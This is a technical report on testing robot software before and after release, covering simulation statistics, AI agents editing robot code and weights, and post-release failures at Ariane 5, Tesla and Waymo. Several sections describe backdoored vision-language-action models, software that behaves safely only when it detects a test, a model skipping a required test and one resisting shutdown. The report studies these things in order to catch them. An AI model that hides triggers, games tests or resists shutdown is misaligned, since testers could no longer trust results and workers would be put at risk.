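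The 100 cases selected for real runs appear to be slightly harder than average, since the simulated success rate was 0.88 on those cases and 0.90 overall. Instead of using the real success rate of 0.80 directly, the method adds this difference to it, giving a corrected rate of 0.80 + (0.90 − 0.88) = 0.82.

Whether this saves real tests depends on how often the two results agree within a pair. They might be distributed like this:

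| | Simulated run succeeds | Simulated run fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Real run succeeds** | 79 | 1 |
| **Real run fails** | 9 | 11 |

The real and simulated results differ in 10 of the 100 pairs. The variance of the difference is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936, compared with 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for the real results alone. If there are enough simulated runs to make their own uncertainty negligible, the 100 pairs give as precise an estimate as about 171 real runs without a simulator (0.16/0.0936 × 100), a saving of about 71 real runs. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 6 percentage points, compared with 8 for the 100 real runs alone.

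With the same totals, the results could also differ in 28 pairs, with only the simulated run succeeding in 18 and only the real run in 10. Roughly that many pairs would differ if success in simulation were unrelated to success in reality. The variance rises to 0.274 and the margin of error to about 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the simulator. In this example, the correction helps only if fewer than about 17 of the 100 pairs differ.

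Testers can avoid the loss by giving the simulator a weight w:

corrected rate = 0.80 + w(0.90 − 0.88).

The best weight is the covariance of the real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones. For the pairs in the table, it is about 0.81, which gives a corrected rate of 0.816. For the unrelated results, it is close to zero, so the rate stays at the real 0.80. Statisticians call this a control variate, and prediction-powered inference is a recent version of the idea.

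A high correlation between simulated and real results across policies does not guarantee any saving. In the example with policies A, B and C, that correlation was 1, but the simulated robot may have failed with entirely different boxes than the real one did. The correction produces a saving only if simulated and real results agree on individual runs.

The correction also needs pairs of real and simulated runs that represent the full set of simulated tests. If the testers perform all 100 real runs in daylight, the correction will not account for the simulator's errors in the dark. A new software version needs new pairs. The simulator may have overestimated the previous person detector's performance by 8 percentage points, but a detector retrained on simulated images could perform better in simulation and no better in the aisle, so the old correction would be too small.

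For rare accidents, the method saves almost no real-world testing. Suppose the simulated robot hits a worker once in 10,000 encounters, and 100 paired runs with a dummy produce no collision in simulation or in reality. The average difference is zero, so the corrected rate is still 1 in 10,000. But by the zero-failure formula, 100 clean runs are consistent with a real collision rate of up to 3 per cent, which is 300 times the simulated rate.

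Stopping distances suit the method better. Suppose load and speed differ between scenarios, so that the stopping distance varies with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. In 30 paired runs, the real robot needs on average 4 centimetres more than the simulated one, and the standard deviation of this difference is only 2 centimetres. The testers can then estimate the average stopping distance as precisely as they could with almost 1,700 real stops. They should still examine the largest of the 30 differences, because the average does not show whether any single stop used up the robot's reserve of 15 centimetres.

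### What field tests of a disinfection robot added

Matched pairs reveal errors only in situations that the testers thought to simulate. Field tests can bring up other situations, as *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, 2022) reports for the Kelo AD, a wheeled robot that disinfects rooms with six ultraviolet lamps. The light is harmful to people, so the robot has cameras on all sides and switches the lamps off when it detects someone nearby. This safety function resembles the warehouse robot's protective stop.

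The developers tested the robot in real rooms from June 2020 to April 2021, while they were still working on its software. Two or three times a week, they held exploratory sessions, in which a developer tried to make the robot fail without following a formal plan and sometimes fixed bugs on the spot. Once a function was fairly stable, they ran endurance tests full-time for a week, with the robot working for long periods. The test reports that Ortega and colleagues analysed cover 238 runs.

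Most of the developers' 16 incident reports concerned hardware, while the notes on individual test runs dealt more with software failures. A simulation without the robot's real wheels, drivers and cables would have been unlikely to produce the hardware incidents. Such incidents also make it harder for the warehouse testers to compare two software versions, because a loose camera cable during the new version's trial can look like a regression in the detector.

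During field testing, the developers also ran more variations than their written procedures listed, often in response to something unexpected, and added the useful ones to later endurance tests. According to Ortega and colleagues, these exploratory sessions helped identify unusual situations the risk assessment could have missed. Early measurements in real rooms also helped the developers decide what performance to require.

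For person detection, the developers divided distances into three zones: one where they were confident that the sensor would detect a person or that the light was harmless, one where they were unsure, and one where they expected the sensor to miss the person. They concentrated their tests on the uncertain zone and its edges. The warehouse testers could do the same around the new stop distance of 1.2 metres, placing dummies at 1.0 to 1.4 metres instead of spacing them evenly along the aisle.

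The written detection tests took place in a real building, but always in the same room, in natural light and with one person. A detector could pass them and still fail at night or in a group of people. Record-keeping was also a weakness. Developers linked recordings to test reports by hand, and Ortega and colleagues had to exclude more than 200 recordings they could not match.

The study does not report how many of the problems earlier laboratory tests had missed, so it does not show how often such tests miss faults. To measure this, the warehouse engineers would have to record, for each field failure, whether the sandbox had included that situation and, if so, whether the robot had passed.

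## AI-written changes and models that behave differently under test

An AI agent can write a new version of a robot's software in a few hours, and it can write many more versions than a team of engineers could. If enough versions go through the same tests, one may pass by luck. Some neural networks pose a different problem, because they work well in every test and fail only on inputs the tests didn't cover.

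### How AI agents change robot software

These agents are language models that can run programs, read the results and try again. They can change a robot most directly by writing its control program. In the warehouse, an engineer might ask an agent to reduce unnecessary stops, and the agent would rewrite the stop logic, run it in a simulator and revise it until the robot stopped less often.

An agent can also revise a skill. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system in which a language model plans each step and separate software checks it and carries it out. A skill in ETA is a set of written instructions for how the planner should reason, check its work and recover from mistakes. It contains no motor commands, but editing it can change how the robot behaves, and engineers who look only for changes in code would miss the edit.

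An agent can retrain a policy by writing a training program that produces new weights, or it can edit the weights directly. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a language model with 27 billion parameters change its own weights between periods of work in a simulated household. The one edit it kept changed only one of its 1,184 tensors (arrays of weights). That edit reduced the share of wasted steps in 98 per cent of the test tasks, so a small edit can affect behaviour in almost every task.

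Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026) write in *Self-evolving Embodied AI* that existing robots can improve themselves in only some respects, and that changing a model's own design is the least mature of these.

### What AI agents can do on robotics benchmarks

*RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 51 robot engineering tasks, all in simulation. The agents controlled robots, trained policies, wrote programs that estimate an object's position, and designed mechanical parts. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.4, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 64.0, and the weakest agent scored 16.3. Running GPT-6 Astra on the whole benchmark cost about $3,900.

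RLE-Bench separates development from grading. The agent works in a public simulator, with limited time and no web search, and submits a program, a trained model or a design. The evaluators move only that submission into a separate environment, which holds the hidden random seeds, the reference material and the simulator's exact internal state. A grading program runs the submission in a restricted process and produces the only official score. In the tasks on training vision-language-action models (VLAs), the evaluators transfer only the agent's training program and use it to retrain the model, so weights the agent produced during development do not count.

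In these VLA tasks, agents could request preliminary scores while they worked. The submitted version beat the agent's first preliminary score in 29 of 36 sessions. When the official test used the same kind of conditions, the final preliminary score was within 5 percentage points of the official one. When the official test added disturbances the agents had never seen, the official score was 19 points lower in one simulator and 41 points lower in another. Several agents had practised on disturbances they invented, but none of them closed the gap.

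An agent with access to the warehouse robot's simulated stop tests in good light will probably improve how the robot stops in good light, but testers should not expect the same improvement in the dark.

Agents also missed physical consequences that the instructions mentioned without explaining how to test for them. One task was to design a wheeled base that could carry any of three robot arms. Most designs were structurally valid, but every agent scored zero for static stability with the worst of the three arms. None of the benchmark's tasks involves changing an existing safety function. Ma and colleagues also caution that results in simulation do not establish safety on real robots.

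In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents depend on information and time that a real robot would not have. Their exam contains 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots, and they ran eight agents on 456 of the harder ones. In the Standard setting, the agent gets only sensor data and normally cannot restart the task, but the simulation pauses while the agent thinks. In the Realtime setting, the simulation does not pause. In the Privileged setting, the agent can read the simulator's exact state and restart as often as it likes. A grading program outside the agent's control decides whether each attempt succeeded.

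| Agent's model | Standard, 456 tests | Privileged, 391 tests | Realtime, 54 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |

The columns cover different sets of tasks, but the gaps remain when the tasks are the same. On the 391 tasks with a Privileged test, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was only 30 per cent in the Standard setting. On the 54 tasks with a Realtime test, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 when the simulation waited and 17 when it did not. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. GPT-6 Astra's results may be lower because Wang and colleagues removed tasks that a smaller model from the same family could solve.

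If an AI agent develops a stop function using the worker's exact position from the simulator, the function may not cope with the detector's errors. If the simulation pauses during each calculation, the agent has no reason to make the calculation fast, and the function may be too slow on the real robot.

### How the best of many edits can win by luck

Grading in a fresh environment prevents an agent from altering the tests, but not from getting lucky. Suppose a policy completes 70 per cent of its tasks, and an agent writes 20 edits that have no real effect. It tries each edit on 50 tasks. The success rate then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

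√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

The highest of 20 such results is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value:

0.70 + 1.87 × 0.065 ≈ 0.82.

If an agent tests 20 edits that have no effect, each on 50 tasks, and the robot's true success rate is 70 per cent, there is a 56 per cent chance that the robot will complete at least 41 tasks with one or more of the edits. Such an edit seems to raise the success rate to 82 per cent or more, but this is selection error. The chance of that result for any single edit is only 4 per cent, so it looks convincing to someone who does not know about the other 19.

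Fresh tasks expose the error because the luck does not carry over. On 256 new tasks, the winning edit would usually score between 64 and 76 per cent, clearly below 82. But the new tasks lose their value if the agent can use them repeatedly. If it tried all 20 edits on them and kept the best, that edit would score about 75 per cent on average, again without any real improvement.

Choosing among versions by their test results also weakens the upper bound that failure-free tests place on the failure rate. A stop function that fails in 0.3 per cent of encounters has a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without failing. If an agent submits 20 versions that are all this bad, and they fail independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Testers could bring that chance back to 5 per cent by requiring about 2,000 clean runs from every version, but choosing one version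 and giving it a fresh set of 1,000 runs takes fewer runs.

The testers therefore need to record how many versions have gone through the official tests. An agent can try 500 versions in its own simulator without weakening the official result, as long as it submits only one to the official tests and has not seen those tests before.

### An apparent gain that reserved tasks did not confirm

Fan and colleagues built a test on fresh tasks into their system. Their agent received household instructions as text, such as "cool a mug and put it in a cabinet", and replied with one command at a time. Many of its replies hit the length limit before giving a command, which wasted a step.

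Between work periods, in sessions the paper calls nights, the agent could examine its record and edit its weights. It could run the edited and unedited versions on the same practice tasks with the same random seeds. The surrounding software labelled any difference of less than two standard errors as noise. The researchers withheld 300 of the 3,553 practice tasks from the agent. When the agent tried to keep an edit, the software ran both versions once on 256 of these reserved tasks.

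On the fourth night, the agent's own tests showed a rise in completed tasks. The rise never exceeded two standard errors, but the agent asked for the confirmation anyway. The reserved tasks showed no gain, so the agent withdrew the edit. It concluded that it had probably fitted the edit to the practice tasks, though a rise that small could equally have been luck.

The agent kept only one edit in four nights, on the second night. The researchers retested that edit on tasks they had not used on any of the nights, with 48 runs of each task. The edited agent completed 45.2 per cent of them, compared with 41.6 per cent for the original, and the 95 per cent interval for the gain was 1.9 to 5.2 percentage points. The improvement is real, but one successful edit in a text simulation is weak evidence for the continual self-improvement that the paper claims.

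The average also hides many worse outcomes. Among pairs of runs with the same task and seed, 15.5 per cent went from failure to success and 11.9 per cent from success to failure. Some of these reversals are random, because a small difference in one reply can change everything that follows. For a protective stop, engineers would still have to examine each new failure.

The rule for keeping an edit would also be too lenient for a safety function. An edit is kept if the fault the agent tried to fix has clearly decreased and the share of completed tasks is not clearly lower. In the second night's confirmation, the standard error for completed tasks was 2.1 percentage points, so a measured loss of up to about 4 points would have counted as noise.

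The agent also makes the final decision. That worked on these four nights, but a smaller model (9 billion parameters) edited two tensors without asking for a test. The software ran the confirmation anyway, and the edit failed. For safety-critical software, it is better if the agent cannot skip the test or overrule the result.

### Checks that an update must pass

In ETA, the agent can propose an update but cannot put it into use. The system's own software adopts an update u only if it passes four checks:

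Promote(u) = D(u) ∧ Q(u) ∧ R(u) ∧ H(u).

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failed check is enough for rejection. In the warehouse, the checks could work like this:

| Check | How it works | What it could stop in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| D, contract check | Fixed rules reject an update with the wrong format or forbidden content | A skill that tells the robot to ignore the person detector near the packing tables |
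| Q, isolated review | A review takes place in a separate context from the one that produced the update | Advice to pass a worker on the left in an aisle that is too narrow |
| R, same-task replay | The old and updated versions repeat the original task with the same seed, and the updated one must succeed | A "lesson" from a delivery that does not help even with that delivery |
| H, held-out comparison | Both versions run on new tasks, and the update must bring a gain without a safety regression | A shortcut that works in only one aisle |

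The agent may not rewrite the robot's basic tools, controllers or safety rules. An update may not store coordinates or reuse positions from earlier runs. The agent also cannot declare its own success, because the system accepts only results from the simulator whose identifiers match the current run.

Chen and colleagues report five studies of such updates in simulation, and no update passed all four checks. In one study, the robot succeeded in 4 of 30 runs without the update and in 1 of 30 with it. That difference could be chance, but the rule requires a gain, so the update is still rejected. Another update made the robot open its gripper too early.

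These results show that the checks reject weak updates, but not whether they would accept a good one or catch one that makes the robot both more productive and more dangerous. In one study, the robot failed all 30 runs even without the update, so the update could not have lowered its success rate.

Updates permitted under the ban on editing safety rules can still be unsafe. For example, a skill might send the warehouse robot on the shortest route through the busiest aisle, where the unchanged stop function would have to act more often. The ban would also exclude the warehouse release, since it changes the stop distance. Engineers would have to make and test that change outside such a system.

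In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) survey robots that keep changing after they enter service. They sort existing safety methods into five layers and assess how mature each one is. They also propose a check in which a learned world model verifies each update before the robot adopts it, within limits set by human oversight. They present this check as a mathematical formulation, whereas Chen and colleagues and Fan and colleagues ran theirs on actual updates.

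In that formulation, the robot's objective is to maximise its usefulness over its lifetime, minus one penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify and another for losing abilities it already had. Safety is a separate condition that every version must meet. If losing an ability counts only as a penalty, a robot that no longer detects crouching workers could still score higher overall by delivering more boxes. To prevent this, the safety condition must explicitly include detecting crouching workers.

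According to a survey by Nguyen and colleagues, existing systems do not explicitly enforce a rule that updates must never reduce safety-critical abilities. Existing safeguards also largely overlook changes to the robot's body, such as a new gripper or a recalibrated sensor. The researchers propose measuring a safety-regression rate over a robot's whole series of updates, but they found no standard benchmark for robots that change continually. Their proposed check would also be subject to errors in its world model, such as errors about contact forces.

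### Models with a hidden trigger

All these checks compare how versions behave in the tests. A model with a backdoor, or hidden trigger, behaves normally until a particular object or pattern appears, so it can pass every test that lacks the trigger.

Researchers have built such triggers into robot models. *BadVLA* (2025) reports that a single visual trigger disrupted vision-language-action models across several tasks, robots and environments, while they performed normally without it. An ordinary comparison of success rates would therefore not have revealed the problem.

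*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, describes two such attacks in a simulated task where the robot was supposed to put two groceries in a basket. Under the BadVLA attack, the robot moved away from the groceries when the trigger was in view. Under GoBA, it picked up and carried a different object. Its movements remained coherent, so a monitor that checks only for jerky or impossible motion would probably not have detected the attack.

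A trigger differs from an ordinary rare fault because someone can choose when it appears. The bound from clean runs holds only for the mix of situations in the tests, and an attacker who knows the trigger can make it appear in every encounter on a particular day.

Conditional behaviour can also arise without an attacker. Suppose every person in the training images wears a reflective vest, and the detector learns to look for vests. If the test dummies wear vests too, the detector passes its tests and then misses a visitor in a dark coat. Testers can find this fault by varying the dummies' clothing. An attacker's trigger is much harder to find this way, because it could be almost any pattern or object.

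Hashes do not help if the trigger was already in the weights when the engineers first received them. The attack in *BadVLA* assumes the victim has someone else train the model. The warehouse engineers should therefore record who trained the detector and on what data, as well as which file they tested. A laser scanner that does not use the model would still stop the robot for a person when the trigger appeared, but it would not prevent the arm from picking up the wrong box.

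### Can a robot's software recognise a test?

Software can also behave safely only when it detects a test, so that its dangerous behaviour appears only in use. Engineers have deliberately built machines that do this. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and ran the full emission controls only during those tests.

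A sandbox gives robot software similar clues. In ROS 2, any program can read the setting that makes programs use the simulator's clock. An AI agent rewarded for passing simulated tests could write stop logic that behaves differently when that setting is on. Engineers can find such a rule by reading the code. A neural network might respond to clues such as unusually clean images or a dummy on a rail, and engineers cannot read its weights the way they read code.

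A robot model could recognise a test and behave differently, but that possibility is not evidence that any model has done so. The BadVLA and GoBA attacks show that people can train a robot model to react to a visual cue, but not that a model has learned by itself to tell a test from real use. Evidence about chatbots does not settle the question either, since a chatbot may recognise a test from the wording of a question, while a robot policy works largely from camera images and joint positions. If a robot does worse in the aisle than in simulation, the cause may be blurred images or a slippery floor.

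Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2026 that a language model controlling a robot sometimes resisted shutdown. Resisting shutdown is different from recognising a test.

Testers can check directly for test recognition by running the same scenarios twice and changing only the suspected clue. They might hide the simulator's clock setting from the stop logic, or add realistic camera noise to the images. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of runs, the robot fails only without the clue in 12 pairs and only with the clue in none. If the clue made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 2,000 such experiments. The testers would still have to rule out that the added noise had made the worker harder to detect, or that hiding the clock setting had changed the timing.

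## Software changes that failed after release

Inquiry boards and vehicle regulators have documented some software failures in enough detail to work out which test could have found the fault. Three such cases are the guidance software reused from Ariane 4 in the Ariane 5 rocket, a Tesla driver-assistance update from 2021, and a Waymo robotaxi release from 2025. None involves a warehouse robot. The recall reports that US carmakers must file cover only motor vehicles and their equipment, so a fault in a warehouse robot's software would not appear in them.

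Cases selected because the software failed cannot show how often isolated testing misses a fault, because faults that engineers catch before release rarely reach the public record. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) states that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 deal successfully with thousands of problems.

### Ariane 5: old software on a faster rocket

The first Ariane 5 took off on 4 June 1996. About 30 seconds later, it swung off course, broke up and exploded. It was carrying four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million, as Furniss reported for the aviation site FlightGlobal.

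Two identical units, called inertial reference systems, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the standby unit. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

One function in this software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for a while after lift-off, so that the launch team could resume a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. It then caused the loss of the rocket in five steps:

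1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a value that depended on this velocity grew larger than it ever had on the older rocket.
2. The software tried to convert the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. This caused an error.
3. The standby unit shut down, because the specification required a shutdown after any error. The active unit ran the same software and failed about 0.05 seconds later.
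4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that did not exist.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the force of the air tore it apart.

The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds after the error.

Engineers had known that seven variables could cause this kind of error. They protected only four, because the computer's workload was supposed to stay below 80 per cent and they believed that the other three could not grow too large. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

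The standby unit could protect the rocket from a broken component but not from a programming error in both units. Likewise, a second computer running the warehouse robot's stop logic would not help if both copies let the robot keep driving when the camera returned NaN.

#### The tests that left out the real unit

The supplier tested the reference unit rigorously against environmental conditions, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no trajectory requirement to test against.

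Engineers also ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight with much of the real equipment connected. But they replaced the two reference units with software that imitated the units' output, so the simulations never executed the faulty conversion.

The project originally planned to connect the real units and feed them simulated sensor signals. It dropped this plan in 1992, partly because the units' own tests had supposedly already shown that they worked. The simulated signals were also too imprecise for checking navigation, and the simulator updated only every 6 milliseconds, while the units worked in cycles of 1 millisecond.

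The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision was wrong. A less precise simulation with the real units would have been better, because engineers could establish the navigation's precision separately. According to Furniss, the project manager for the lost satellites was harsher, saying that management had refused to approve a system test when it chose the Ariane 4 equipment.

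The board concluded that a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test would have exposed the failure. Testers would have fed the accelerations of the predicted flight into a real unit while a turntable rotated it. The evidence for this conclusion is unusually good for a judgement made in hindsight, because investigators later ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events.

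The warehouse engineers would make a similar mistake if they moved the stop logic to a base that drives twice as fast and relied on the test results from the slower one.

### Tesla: a fault after waking from sleep

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software release over the air to cars in the early-access programme for its Full Self-Driving Beta. The next morning, drivers began to report false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. Tesla recalled the release by replacing it with another over-the-air update.

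According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a software release affected 11,728 cars and introduced a communication fault between two on-board chips. The fault appeared when a car woke from Sentry Mode, in which it monitors its surroundings while parked, or from Summon Standby Mode, in which it stays ready for its owner to summon it. In these modes, one of the chips sleeps to save power.

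After waking, the chips could lose contact with each other, and the video-processing neural networks on one chip then ran irregularly. The networks could produce negative velocities for nearby vehicles, which could trigger a warning or emergency braking.

A wrong velocity can make a car brake. Suppose a car follows another at the same speed, 30 metres behind. The gap is constant, so there is no reason to brake. If the software wrongly calculates that the gap is shrinking by 20 metres per second, it predicts a collision in 1.5 seconds and brakes suddenly, which may cause a collision with the car behind. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the actual fault.

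Tesla does not say in the recall report what tests the release had passed before 23 October. It describes only the overnight tests its engineers ran on the corrected version before sending it out on 25 October. By then, the engineers could reliably reproduce the original fault.

This suggests that a bench test with both real chips could have found the fault before release. The testers would have put one chip to sleep, woken it and then fed simulated traffic to the camera inputs. But they would have had to think of that sequence first, whereas Tesla's engineers already had drivers' reports to guide them.

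Finding the fault through ordinary test drives would have been slow. Tesla received 39 reports that may relate to it, or about one for every 300 cars. If one car in 300 shows a fault, testers need about 900 cars to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The true share of cars affected was probably higher, because some drivers will not have reported a false alarm and Tesla began disabling the affected functions within hours.

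The case also shows a weakness in tests that always start from a clean state. If the warehouse testers restart the robot's computer before every run, they will never test a robot that has just woken at its charging dock. They can cover this situation and keep the runs repeatable by defining several starting states, including one in which part of the computer is asleep.

### Waymo: driving on past a stopped school bus

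In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then passed them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software release that could cause a car waiting for a school bus to drive on. The release was dated 20 August, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that change, the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and move it to clear the road.

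A change impact analysis should reveal this kind of dependency, as it did for the warehouse robot's detector and stop logic.

Waymo does not say in the recall report how it tested the August release. A simulation could have revealed the fault if the car had waited in positions where it might seem to block the bus and each run had continued until the bus retracted its stop arm. A run that ended as soon as the car stopped would have counted as a pass. Running the old and new versions on the same encounters would also have shown that the car stayed where it was under the old version.

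#### Violations after the fix

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December. The fix was meant to stop the cars from driving on because the road was clear when they should have waited for the bus. Waymo says it validated the fix successfully but does not explain how.

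The Austin school district soon disputed that the fix worked. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, and in one of those five, a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused.

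The five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. Later violations are better evidence, and the district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more in eight weeks, compared with an earlier average of 1.5 a week. If holidays took up three of the eight weeks, the earlier rate would have produced seven or eight violations. Even with no change in the rate, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer, so the figures do not show whether the fix reduced it.

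In early December, the district provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director said the session was meant to test the software, and that two or three more violations followed. Waymo told The Independent it was collecting data on light patterns. Such data could help a car recognise a bus, but the fault in the recall report affected cars that had already stopped or begun to stop for one.

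A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix may have worked as intended, because nothing in the account suggests that the car drove on to clear the road.

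Meanwhile, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had asked Waymo for all relevant tests and simulations, and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and Austin's bus cameras record more than 7,000 illegal passes a year. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing how often each group encounters a stopped bus.

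In November 2026, NHTSA (2026) began a formal review of whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. This confirms that violations continued, but not that the fix had no effect, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before then. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

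Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure because the police do not see every violation and schools close for the summer.

### Four causes

The faults fall under four causes, and a single failure can have more than one:

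| Cause | In these cases | Possible equivalent in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Condition not modelled | No test of the reference unit included Ariane 5's trajectory | The simulator has no plastic film on the floor |
| Sequence not tried | A Tesla wakes from sleep and then meets traffic; a Waymo car stops for a bus and then has to keep waiting | The robot leaves standby just as a worker walks past |
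| Configuration different from the tested one | Ariane's flight simulations used a substitute for the real reference units | The tests use the original brakes, but the release has gentler braking |
| Wrong requirement | Ariane's units had to shut down after any error; Waymo's software could put clearing the road ahead of waiting | A rule to make way for forklifts overrides the protective stop |

The Ariane inquiry established what the tests had left out, but the claim that Tesla and Waymo did not try the sequences that failed is inferred from the faults. Either company may have tested its sequence too few times, or with a pass criterion that missed the problem.

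A wrong requirement is harder to find than the other causes, because software that follows it passes any test based on it. Ariane's reference units shut down as their specification required, so a tester would have needed to check whether the rocket stayed on course to detect the failure. The warehouse testers should likewise judge the robot by its distance from the worker, even when every module meets its specification.

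Testers can treat the remote assistant's wrong answer like a sensor fault, although it does not fit any of the four causes. They can give the car a false "No" in simulation and check whether it stays stopped while its own cameras show an extended stop arm.

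## Shadow running, limited release and rollback

After a new version passes its sandbox tests, engineers can introduce it to the warehouse in steps. The first is shadow running, in which the new version receives live camera images and engineers record its output while the old version controls the robot. Next, they let the new version control a few robots under restricted conditions and monitor them. If nothing goes wrong, they release it to more robots. Otherwise, they return the robots to the previous version (a rollback).

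### What shadow running can show

Shadow running tests the new person detector on real workers without letting it control the brakes. In the fleet of 1,000 robots, it covers 100,000 encounters a day. The engineers can examine cases where the old and new detectors disagree. If only the old one found a worker, that suggests a regression. The comparison does not reveal workers whom both detectors missed, so the engineers need a second source, such as a laser scanner or a person who checks a random sample of images.

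The new version needs its own processor during the shadow run. A new image arrives every 100 milliseconds, and running both detectors on the robot's computer would take 150 milliseconds per image, so the shadow run could delay the old version's stop commands. A second computer avoids this, but timings measured there do not apply to the robot's own computer.

The main weakness of shadow running, as with recorded images, is that the new version's commands never affect its later input. Suppose the robot drives towards a standing worker at 1.5 metres per second. The old version orders a stop 1.5 metres from the worker. The new version orders it at 1.2 metres, 0.2 seconds later, just as the brakes begin to act on the old version's command. From then on, the camera images come from a robot that is already slowing down. The log shows when the new version ordered the stop, but not whether the robot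 would have stopped in time on that order alone.

Shadow running also hides errors that build up over time. If a new steering program aims half a degree too far to the left, the old version keeps the robot on course and the log shows only a small, constant difference between the two. With the new program in control, the robot could be 9 centimetres off course after 10 metres.

Engineers therefore learn more from shadow running about perception than about planning or motion control. They can partly make up for this by starting a closed-loop simulation from a moment when the two versions disagreed, with the new version in control.

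### Releasing to a few robots first

The engineers could then let the new version control ten robots. They might limit these robots to 0.6 metres per second, keep them out of the busiest aisles and station a supervisor nearby with an emergency stop.

In a limited release, ten robots together encounter workers 1,000 times a day. If the new version stops too late once in 10,000 encounters, the engineers can expect one late stop every ten days, compared with ten a day in the full fleet. The limited release reduces the harm, but the engineers need just as many encounters to find the fault. By the zero-failure formula, they need about 30 days without a late stop to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

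The result of a limited release holds only under its restrictions, because a robot that stops in time at 0.6 metres per second may not do so at 1.5. It is safer to lift one restriction at a time and start a new count after each.

Some faults appear on only a few machines. Tesla's faulty release of October 2021 produced about one report for every 300 cars. If a fault shows up on one robot in 300, there is a 97 per cent chance that none of ten robots will show it. Engineers can improve their chances of finding such a fault by choosing robots from several sites, with different floors, lighting and settings.

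The team should also watch similar robots that still run the old version. If both groups start stopping more often in December, the cause may be winter clothing rather than the new software. The team should decide in advance what triggers a rollback. For example, they could roll back if any robot uses more than 5 of its 15 centimetres of reserve during a stop, instead of waiting for a collision.

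### A staged upgrade process tested in simulation

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, built a process that covers most of these steps, though for a single robot. The robot's skills, such as grasping an object, are separate modules, and each new version of a module has to pass four compatibility checks:

| Check | Question | What it could find in the warehouse | Result of a problem |
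|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the rest of the software still use the module? | The new detector gives distances in centimetres, but the stop logic expects metres | Rejection |
| Policy | Do the existing safety rules cover everything the module may do? | A new arm skill sends commands straight to the motors | Rejection or human review |
| Behaviour | Do its success rate, speed, retries, rule violations and anomalies resemble the old version's? | The robot delivers more boxes but brakes hard more often | Only further sandbox or shadow tests |
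| Recovery | If the module fails, can the robot stop safely and return to the old version? | The new version no longer reports a camera failure | Activation only with monitoring and a rollback ready |

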